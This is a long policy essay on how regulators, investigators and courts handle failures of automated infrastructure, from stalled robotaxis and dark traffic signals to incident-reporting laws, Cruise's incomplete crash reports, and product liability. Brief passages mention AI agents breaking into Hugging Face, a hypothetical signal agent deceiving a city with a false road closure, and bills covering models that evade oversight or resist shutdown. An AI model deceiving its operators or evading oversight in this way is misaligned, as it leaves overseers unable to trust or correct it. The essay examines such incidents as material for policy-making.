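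In June 2025, San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times in one afternoon and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The same thing happened on a larger scale six months later. State regulators do not seem to be treating emergency plans and drills as urgent. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from the commission that licenses robotaxi services, covers exemptions, airports and permit reinstatement, among other things, but has no section on emergency plans.

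Somebody on duty must also have the authority to stop the service, so that stopping it doesn't depend on an outside official reaching an executive. The FAA halted departures about twenty minutes after its network became unstable in November 2026. Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* (2026), a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the mayor demanded the stop in a message to one of the company's chief executives.

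A written threshold would be quicker. In the example, the duty manager could stop new trips once requests had exceeded 80 a minute for five minutes. At that point 200 requests would be waiting, with a delay of two and a half minutes. The manager should be able to stop trips without asking anyone and without a penalty for false alarms, because stopping needlessly for half an hour costs some fares, while waiting too long may hold up an ambulance.

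Operators should measure how much of the normal workload their staff can handle manually, testing at full volume rather than with a few sample cases. If staff can handle only 8 per cent, the plan must specify how to reduce demand to that level and whose work goes first. An air traffic service might prioritise medical flights, and a benefits office might prioritise people whose payment is due that day. A robotaxi company has to count its recovery crews. Waymo told KQED that its own staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars in the blackout, so a city planning for an earthquake would want to know how long the last of them was left in the road.

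Cities may lose some of their ability to operate without automation as it spreads. Smith notes that a now-disbanded US government advisory committee recommended studying how a loss of skills or workers would affect evacuations. If robotaxis replace most taxi drivers, fewer people will be available to drive others out of a burning district when the network is down.

Emergency services need a way to reach the operator and a way to move the car. A California law required companies, from July 2026, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That is much shorter than 53 minutes, but the car may still be blocking the street after someone answers, so cities should also measure the time until the car is gone. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want to send warnings to avoid an area directly to Waymo's software. At a hearing in March, a Waymo manager could not commit to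 this.

San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and if a remote worker cannot move the car, the company may let the firefighters drive it. The last two steps depend on a connection and an available remote worker, which are the things most likely to be missing in a disaster. A physical key on every fire engine would work without either. It would also attract thieves, so the car should accept the key only when stationary, limit its speed afterwards and record each use.

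## Reporting failures and investigating them independently

Many laws require whoever runs or sells a failed system to report the failure to a public authority, often within days. These duties tend to depend on the cause. An attack must be reported to one authority and an AI malfunction to another, while an ordinary defect may not have to be reported at all. The operator often doesn't know the cause until the deadline has passed. More than two weeks after the US ground stop of November 2026, the companies involved still disagreed about what had caused it.

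Suppose again that one serious failure in fifty is an attack. On the first day, an operator has little reason to think its own failure is the attack. If the law requires operators to report only attacks, all fifty failures may go unreported until someone has diagnosed them.

### Four reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services. CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has a standing order on automated vehicles. The order's third amendment took effect in June 2025.

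| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
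| NIS2 | An incident in an operator's computer systems severely disrupts its service or causes others considerable damage, or could do so | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | National cyber response team or regulator | Anonymised totals; single incidents if the public needs to know |
| CIRCIA | The operator reasonably believes that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anonymised quarterly reports |
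| NHTSA standing order | A crash with automated driving in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before | 5 days if serious, monthly for many lesser crashes | NHTSA | Data on each crash, with some fields withheld |

Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for those. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. Reports under Article 73 should begin on the same dates.

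The European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 interpret "indirectly" broadly. If a doctor relies on a wrong AI analysis and harms a patient, the supplier has to report it even though the doctor made the decision. The Act covers infrastructure more narrowly. Disruption has to be both serious and irreversible, so a signal network that works again the next day probably doesn't qualify. Road traffic software is high-risk only if it is a safety component, so a program that merely shortens queues may fall outside the Act. And if another EU law already requires an equivalent report, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

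NIS2 comes closest to solving the problem of reporting an incident before its cause is known. Operators must report incidents based on their effect on the service, so defects count as well as attacks. In the 24-hour warning, the operator must indicate whether it suspects a malicious act, and it can revise that later. The final report gives the likely root cause, or describes progress if the incident is ongoing.

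Under CIRCIA, a cyber incident involves somebody acting without lawful authority, which excludes an ordinary defect. CISA's commentary on its proposed rule partly covers incidents of unknown cause, which an operator must still report if it reasonably believes they may have been unauthorised. CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved the date to May 2026. Operators have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect, so they should check its status before relying on the proposed version.

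### A signal network that fails for no known reason

Suppose a city's traffic signals go dark at 8 am on 1 March, and a cyclist is seriously injured at a dark junction. Engineers restore the signals on fixed timings that evening but don't find the cause until 11 March. Nobody suspects an attack before then. The table shows when the first report would be due under three of the duties, assuming that all three are in force, that the signal software counts as high-risk AI, and that the city is in the EU for the first two duties and in the US for the third.

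| Cause found on 11 March | NIS2 | Article 73 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defective router | 2 March | No report | No report |
| The AI model misread the traffic and shut the signals down | 2 March | 16 March at the latest | No report |
| An intruder sent forged commands to the controllers | 2 March | Probably no report | 14 March |

In the US city, the public authorities might go thirteen days without official notice of an attack that other cities could have guarded against. If a driverless taxi had crashed at a dark junction and put somebody in hospital, its operator would have had to report the crash to NHTSA within five days, whatever had happened to the signals. NHTSA would still have no report about the signal network.

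Under Article 73, a supplier must also tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. If the supplier wants to install a corrected model on 3 March, it has to decide whether to notify them without yet knowing whether the old model was involved. The safe choice is to notify them, keep a copy of the old model and then install the new one.

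Interaction failures are harder still, because the city can see the harm but can't see inside either supplier's product. It therefore makes sense to give the operator the first duty to report, triggered by something it can measure, such as the number of junctions out of service for more than an hour. The suppliers would then have to help explain the failure.

### How aviation investigates without blame

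After an authority receives a report of a failure, someone still has to find out why it happened. Aviation has the most developed practice for this, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. Courts and regulators decide separately who was to blame or who should pay.

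The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to the failure. In the NATS outage, an investigator not appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority could have asked why the Authority had not audited changes to the flight-plan software.

A state may release witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than investigation, such as a prosecution, only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations. A technician who expects a prosecutor to read the interview will say less, or nothing. After the 2026 ground stop, the FAA could not interview the technician.

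The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can each send a representative, who may bring experts from the manufacturer or the airline. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes such companies parties to its investigations. They help collect facts but take no part in the final analysis, and their lawyers may not represent them. This gives investigators expertise they could never keep on staff, but it also gives companies with a stake in the outcome access to the evidence. The Board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla, which had published its own explanation of a fatal crash in California during the investigation.

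Annex 13 also sets a timetable. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within twelve months if they can. Participating countries normally get 60 days to comment on the draft. An authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say how it will respond.

If the US Attorney General finds signs that a crash was an intentional crime, the NTSB must hand the lead to the FBI. While the cause is still unclear, it is therefore also unclear which agency will be in charge. Safety investigators have to collect evidence that could later stand up in court, without promising witnesses more protection than they can give.

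The practice has spread outside transport. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has worked in a similar way since 2023, and the law protects what staff tell it. Hospitals are as complicated as signal networks, so there is no obvious reason to limit the method to accidents that leave physical wreckage.

### What US investigators can examine when nothing crashes

The NTSB can investigate some recurring transport problems even without a crash. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, although no child had been hurt. NHTSA can investigate a suspected vehicle defect and order a recall before anyone is injured.

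Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB is set up to find out why a signal network stopped. NHTSA's powers cover vehicles and their equipment, not junctions. The NTSB could perhaps argue that a failed signal network is a transport problem, but it would have little reason to assign scarce staff if the only result was a long traffic jam. The Federal Communications Commission can investigate a telephone outage, as it did after AT&T's in February 2024. An inspector general can audit a department and its contractors, the option Duffy chose for the ground stop. State auditors and the courts would review failures in a benefits program such as Michigan's.

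The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began studying large cyber incidents in 2022, was the nearest thing to a general investigator. It could not compel anyone to testify. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Even with its members in place, the board could have investigated an unexplained outage only after deciding that it was a cyber incident.

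### The UK's inspectors for automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who can investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. As in aviation, their task is to reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take away evidence and question people. Because the Act refers to incidents, not just crashes, inspectors might be able to investigate a street blocked by stalled taxis.

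The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, and these inspectors will have nothing to investigate until it authorises the first vehicle under the Act. Taxis in the pilot schemes planned from spring 2026 may therefore fall outside their remit. A failed signal would also fall outside it unless it affected an authorised vehicle. An inspector investigating a Wuhan-style stoppage in London could ask the taxi company why its cars had not left the road, but might have to rely on other agencies to find out why the mobile network had failed.

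### What Cruise told its regulators

The robotaxi company Cruise, owned by General Motors, reported a serious crash on time but misled the authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect her underneath. The car then tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

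Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to show all of it and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. But Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging and did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew by then. The company's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

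The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. Eleven days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
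| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA, which Cruise admitted |

These add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension cost far more because it took the cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

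Cruise may have left out the dragging to avoid alarming its regulators, but the omission alarmed them. The dragging was also the most useful fact for other companies, because any car that pulls over after a collision needs to detect whether somebody is underneath it. Early reports will always have gaps, and punishing every gap would make companies wait to report until they were certain. The law should distinguish between what a company doesn't yet know and what it knows but leaves out. Regulators can also ask for the original video file and its hash instead of watching the video on a call.

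### Bills for AI incidents

US lawmakers proposed several reporting schemes in 2026, mostly for developers of the most powerful AI models. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. It would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

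Those two measures apply before anything goes wrong. In July, Warner proposed a detailed scheme for reporting incidents in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST would link reports about the same event, identify causal factors and maintain a public database, giving priority to AI in critical infrastructure. A safety incident would include any event that materially raises the risk to life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody is hurt.

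Warner's bill would sensibly have NIST accept reports of suspected incidents, but it would also have NIST separate security incidents from safety incidents, which is often impossible in the first week. A field for "cause unknown" would help. A larger weakness is that NIST would depend on voluntary reports. The database provisions give it no power to demand logs or question witnesses, and it would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Aviation shows that voluntary reporting can work if reporters gain something by it. The US regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days. The bill offers confidentiality but no such waiver.

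Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates to report incidents. They would have seven days from discovering an incident to report it and could add information later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Developers who failed to report could face civil penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

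If Commerce had designated the model behind the invented city's signal agent, the false road closure would probably be reportable. But the duty to report falls on the developer, who may never hear about the closure because the city has the traffic records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, has another gap. One of its triggers is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The signal agent deceived the city, so that trigger might not apply. A separate trigger for losing control of a model might apply, and it requires no proof of harm.

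Moran and Representative Ted Lieu also introduced a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order developers to act against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The department's orders should also require developers to preserve the model and its logs.

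All of these were still proposals in early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Cruz has said he hopes both parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and prefers "self-policing".

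### A standing investigator

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board whose tasks would include analyzing failures retrospectively. The idea has become more pressing since AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research could study that break-in only because OpenAI gave them access. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

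Auditors with access would be a real improvement, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor still has influence over the inquiry. A standing public body could have its own staff, keep a secure place to run models, and require companies to hand over logs on the first day. It could also start investigating sooner. The review panel on the NATS outage had to be set up afterwards, and its final report came out more than fourteen months after the failure.

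An investigator limited to AI incidents would have the same problem as the reporting laws. It might have no authority over an unexplained signal failure, or over the 2026 ground stop, until somebody had shown that AI was involved, which is what the investigation is meant to find out. For infrastructure, it would be better to choose cases by the size of the disruption and give the investigator AI specialists. Failures inside AI laboratories, where nobody doubts that a model was involved, could go to a separate team with the same powers.

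### Cost, secrecy and duplication

Such a body need not cost much. The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and a yearly budget of about $140 million, not much more than the cost of the NATS outage. Sorting reports would also need few staff. If a country had 500 serious infrastructure failures a year and each report took two days to assess, the work would take 1,000 working days, which four to five full-time staff could do. Full investigations take far longer, so the body would have to choose perhaps a dozen failures a year to investigate. Reporting could burden a small operator more than can be seen from these figures, because the engineers who write the report are also the ones repairing the network. Limiting the first report to one page would reduce that burden.

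Companies have a fair claim to protect trade secrets. An investigator may need to see a model's training data or a supplier's source code, which competitors would also want. Aircraft makers face the same problem, and investigators generally handle it by examining confidential material in private and publishing only what explains the accident. Moran's bill goes further and shields the reports themselves from public disclosure. That may encourage honesty, but other operators would learn nothing unless Commerce also published findings with the sensitive details removed.

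The security objection is harder to answer, because a detailed account of how a forged command stopped 400 signals would also show attackers how to repeat it. Investigators can privately warn operators of the same equipment and publish after most of them have fixed it, though fixing old signal controllers might take years. The collected reports would also attract spies. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held security information about US chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. Storing the most sensitive technical details separately from the reports would limit the damage from a similar intrusion.

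Duplicate reporting is already a problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and the new bills would add more. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill under which a large AI contractor could have to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk within 72 hours. Under Moran's bill, the same contractor could also have to tell Commerce about the same incident within seven days. Because the deadlines and forms differ, the two agencies can end up with different accounts of one event, and investigators then have to work out whether the company learned something new or changed its story.

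In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2 and several other EU laws. An operator would submit the facts once, and the system would pass them to each authority entitled to them. For the city with the dark signals, that would mean one report on 2 March with the cause marked as unknown, and a correction on 11 March that reaches everyone who received the report.

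## Permission to operate and liability for harm

A regulator that receives a report with the cause marked as unknown has to decide whether the system may keep running in the meantime. Its options depend largely on what permission the operator needed to start running it. A city can usually buy a traffic-signal agent and switch it on without outside approval, while a driverless taxi company often needs one approval for the vehicle and another for the service.

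### China's freeze on new licences

In April 2026, after Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, three Chinese agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or trials. The agencies told local governments to review their own services, and China stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the ministries did not answer its questions, so the terms for ending the freeze were never clear.

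The freeze on new licences left existing cars on the road. Two rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally. The reported shutdown covered Baidu's service in Wuhan, although the company operates in more than a dozen cities. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud, its cars elsewhere may have had the same weakness. The freeze limited how many more cars a hidden flaw could affect, but it could not prevent another failure among cars already in service.

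Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that each city first had to do its own safety assessment and that the new permits covered only tests. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. Baidu's rivals therefore waited about three months without learning what to fix, unless officials explained it to them privately.

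China had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. A freeze there is therefore not necessarily a judgement about safety.

### The Chinese standard

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry's announcement. The ministry had opened a consultation on 12 February (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on safety requirements*), nearly seven weeks before the Wuhan stoppage, so the stoppage did not prompt the standard.

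According to 数智研究社, the June draft required a car to use its own systems to cope when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the same draft barred level 4 systems from relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance but does not give the wording.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the fallback rules in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). A level 3 car should move to the roadside and a level 4 car to a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic. This is stricter than SAE J3016, which accepts a stop in the car's current path. But Sun described these as goals, so how strict the rules are in practice will depend largely on which exceptions the testers allow.

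Under the June draft, models that already had approval would have until 1 August 2028 to comply. A Baidu subsidiary and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped write the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. These companies know more than regulators about how such cars fail, but they also want a standard their cars can pass.

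Cities add their own rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes Shanghai's new measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October. The guide is unofficial, and its compiler used language models and tells readers to check the original texts. Under the measures, a company must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Even at one officer for every three cars, a fleet the size of Wuhan's 400 cars would need 134 officers, whereas Waymo had one remote operator for every 43 vehicles. After certain serious crashes, a company in Shanghai must suspend its activities immediately.

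A draft revision of China's road traffic law would similarly let national authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that presents a road safety risk. The draft had its first reading in August and is not yet law.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. An AI system that controls pressure in a gas main would probably qualify, while one that forecasts demand to set prices probably would not.

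The list also includes some AI systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Post Office's Horizon, Australia's Robodebt and the NATS flight-plan processor would fall outside it. Driverless cars and aircraft come mainly under separate approval laws.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, document the design, and test for accuracy, robustness and security. The supplier must also build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. For traffic and utility systems, the supplier generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. A city that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a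 risk.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A city that buys a signal agent in early 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the duties apply.

Once the rules are in force, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident has seven days to take appropriate measures. These can include ordering the system off the market if it presents a serious risk. Investigators will often still be looking for the cause by then, so the authority will have to base its decision on evidence that the system is dangerous.

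### A named company in the UK

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator.

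The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for instance if the vehicle no longer meets the test of safe and legal driving. Because that test concerns how the vehicle behaves, a fleet that keeps blocking junctions could fail it before anyone knows whether the software, the network or the remote staff caused the problem. Nobody has tried this yet, because the full system is not due until the second half of 2027.

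Naming a responsible company in advance makes it much quicker to find somebody who can stop the cars, but it doesn't determine who caused a failure. The self-driving entity might be a carmaker that bought its software from one supplier and its mobile connection from another.

### Recalls and permits in the US

US regulators do not approve a car before a manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the agency could establish a defect from the record of failures alone, without identifying an engineering mistake.

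A recall usually means a free repair, which for a robotaxi is often a software update. A manufacturer that disputes a recall order can challenge it in court. A recall doesn't by itself take a taxi service off the road, because states decide whether the service may run.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can immediately suspend a company's permit if its cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public, as it did with Cruise in 2023. In 2025, the department proposed rules that added milder steps, such as capping the fleet or limiting where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. In November 2026, a similarly limited order took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways but left its city service running.

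Under a California law in force since July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message naming an area that cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. That should spare dispatchers the long waits on hold they had during the San Francisco blackout, but cars waiting in a queue for remote advice may not be able to leave.

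### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts setting global rules for automated driving, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* identifies as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first falls under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply it accept one another's vehicle approvals. The second falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members put the agreed requirements into their own national rules. The US and China belong to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one.

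Both texts concern the vehicle and its manufacturer. Each country still decides whether a taxi service may run, and the UN can't suspend one. The rules are likely to change soon. In November, seven members, including China, the EU and the US, proposed further rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

| Authority | Permission before use | Action before anyone knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
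| Chinese national and city authorities | Vehicle approval and local permits | Have halted one service and frozen new licences |
| EU national authorities under the AI Act | Usually the supplier's own assessment | Can order a dangerous system off the market, once the duties apply |
| UK government | Authorisation, with a named company | Can suspend on the evidence of unsafe driving, once the system is running |
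| NHTSA | None | Can order a recall based on the record of failures |
| California DMV | Testing and deployment permits | Can suspend or restrict a service at once |
| UN forum | None; it writes rules for vehicle approval | Cannot suspend anything |

### When an early suspension makes sense

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good argument for acting before the cause is known. On 10 March 2019, one of the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, five months after another crashed in Indonesia. The crashes killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, when the investigation had barely begun, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Investigators later found that in both crashes, flight-control software that did not use AI had pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. Every aircraft of that model had the software, so waiting for a diagnosis would have exposed more passengers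 to the same danger.

Aviation regulators grounded one model and let Airbus planes and older 737s keep flying, whereas China's licence freeze covered companies with no known connection to the Wuhan failure.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a fleet-wide stoppage costs the public 50 million yuan, and closing a company's service for a month costs 2 million. The closure is worthwhile if the chance of the stoppage it would prevent is more than 2/50, or 4 per cent. The company that has just failed for an unknown reason might have a 20 per cent chance of failing again. A rival with its own software and cloud might have a 0.5 per cent chance, so closing the rival would cost 2 million yuan to prevent an expected loss of 250,000.

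Both figures are smaller for a freeze on growth. If the rival wanted to add 100 cars to a fleet of 1,000 and harm rises in proportion to fleet size, the freeze would prevent an expected loss of about 25,000 yuan a month. The freeze could still be worthwhile if the expansion can easily wait, but not if the company has already hired the staff and rented the depot.

Investors may have expected Baidu's rivals to bear a cost. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Baidu's shares fell 3.9 per cent and its rivals' shares fell by less. On 23 July, amid the reports that permits had resumed, Pony AI rose 5.4 per cent and Baidu 2.3 per cent. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons.

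If the rival rents its cloud from the same supplier, however, its risk could easily exceed 4 per cent. Regulators should therefore ask early which suppliers, networks and software versions the companies have in common, because this takes a few days of correspondence, while finding the cause may take months.

A regulator could suspend the failed service at once and give other companies a week to pass one test. In Wuhan, the test could be a lost-connection drill on a closed site. Companies that pass would keep operating as before. The suspension order should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator gives written reasons for extending it. Officials otherwise have a reason to leave it in place, because they would be blamed for a failure after lifting it but don't bear the losses it causes.

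Suspending a transport service can cause harm if people travel less safely without it. Given Waymo's crash record on city streets, a long suspension would probably lead to some extra injuries. Suspending an electricity or benefits system could be much worse. For those systems, the regulator would normally order the operator to switch to a simpler method of control, which is possible only if the operator has kept one.

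### Who pays an injured person

People hurt by an automated system often can't prove which part of it failed. In the UK, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 addresses this by making the insurer compensate the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not whether a sensor, a software update or an intruder caused the vehicle to fail.

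China is also moving some of the burden away from victims. A September 2026 opinion from its Supreme People's Court lets courts require manufacturers, operators and others to hand over complete data on a crash. Under the draft traffic law, the manufacturer would be responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated system was driving, unless it proved that the offences were unrelated to the system.

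The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The claim requires a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive eases the proof in three ways:

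- **Disclosure.** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
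- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A claim over the dark signals

Suppose an EU city buys new signal software and routers in 2027. The signals later go dark, and a cyclist is seriously injured at one of the junctions. She claims €200,000.

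The injured woman's lawyer can point to the dark signals, but they don't show which product failed. The court orders both suppliers to disclose their logs, recent changes and test results. If the software supplier refuses, the court presumes that its software was defective. She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury, unless the damage is typical of such a defect, in which case the court presumes that too.

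Suppose everybody cooperates but the experts still disagree. They put a 45 per cent chance on a defect in the software alone, 35 per cent on a defect in the router alone and 20 per cent on a power cut. If a national court takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent, it can't presume a defect in either product, although there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them was defective. The directive doesn't set a percentage, so courts in different countries may reach different results.

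Other causes are easier for her. In an interaction failure, each supplier may insist that its product worked as specified. But when deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that customers will connect to it. If both products are defective on that basis, she can collect the whole €200,000 from either supplier and leave them to divide the bill.

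If an intruder exploits a security weakness that made a product defective, the manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation, even though a criminal contributed to the harm. The supplier of a learning system also couldn't escape liability simply because the system developed unexpected behaviour after the sale, since courts must take a product's ability to learn into account.

The bus company that lost a day's fares could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim only for injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The bus company and the city would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law, where they may still have to prove who did what. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but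 withdrew it in 2025.

The city itself might be a defendant, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back into service counts as its manufacturer. If the city's engineers rewrote the signal software's objective, the supplier would certainly argue that this applied to the city. If the city had bought everything in 2025, the old 1985 directive would apply, under which the cyclist has to prove the defect herself and courts were unsure whether software alone was a product. Signal equipment can last fifteen years or more, so many claims will fall under the old rules for a long time.

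### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Operators and suppliers usually insure themselves against such costs, but many policies exclude war. An insurer may therefore refuse to pay for damage from an attack by a state, even though it would cover the same damage by a criminal gang.

The leading case concerns NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it soon reached companies far outside Ukraine. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered all risks except those listed. One listed exception was loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The US, the UK and other governments attributed NotPetya to Russia's military, and the insurers refused to pay.

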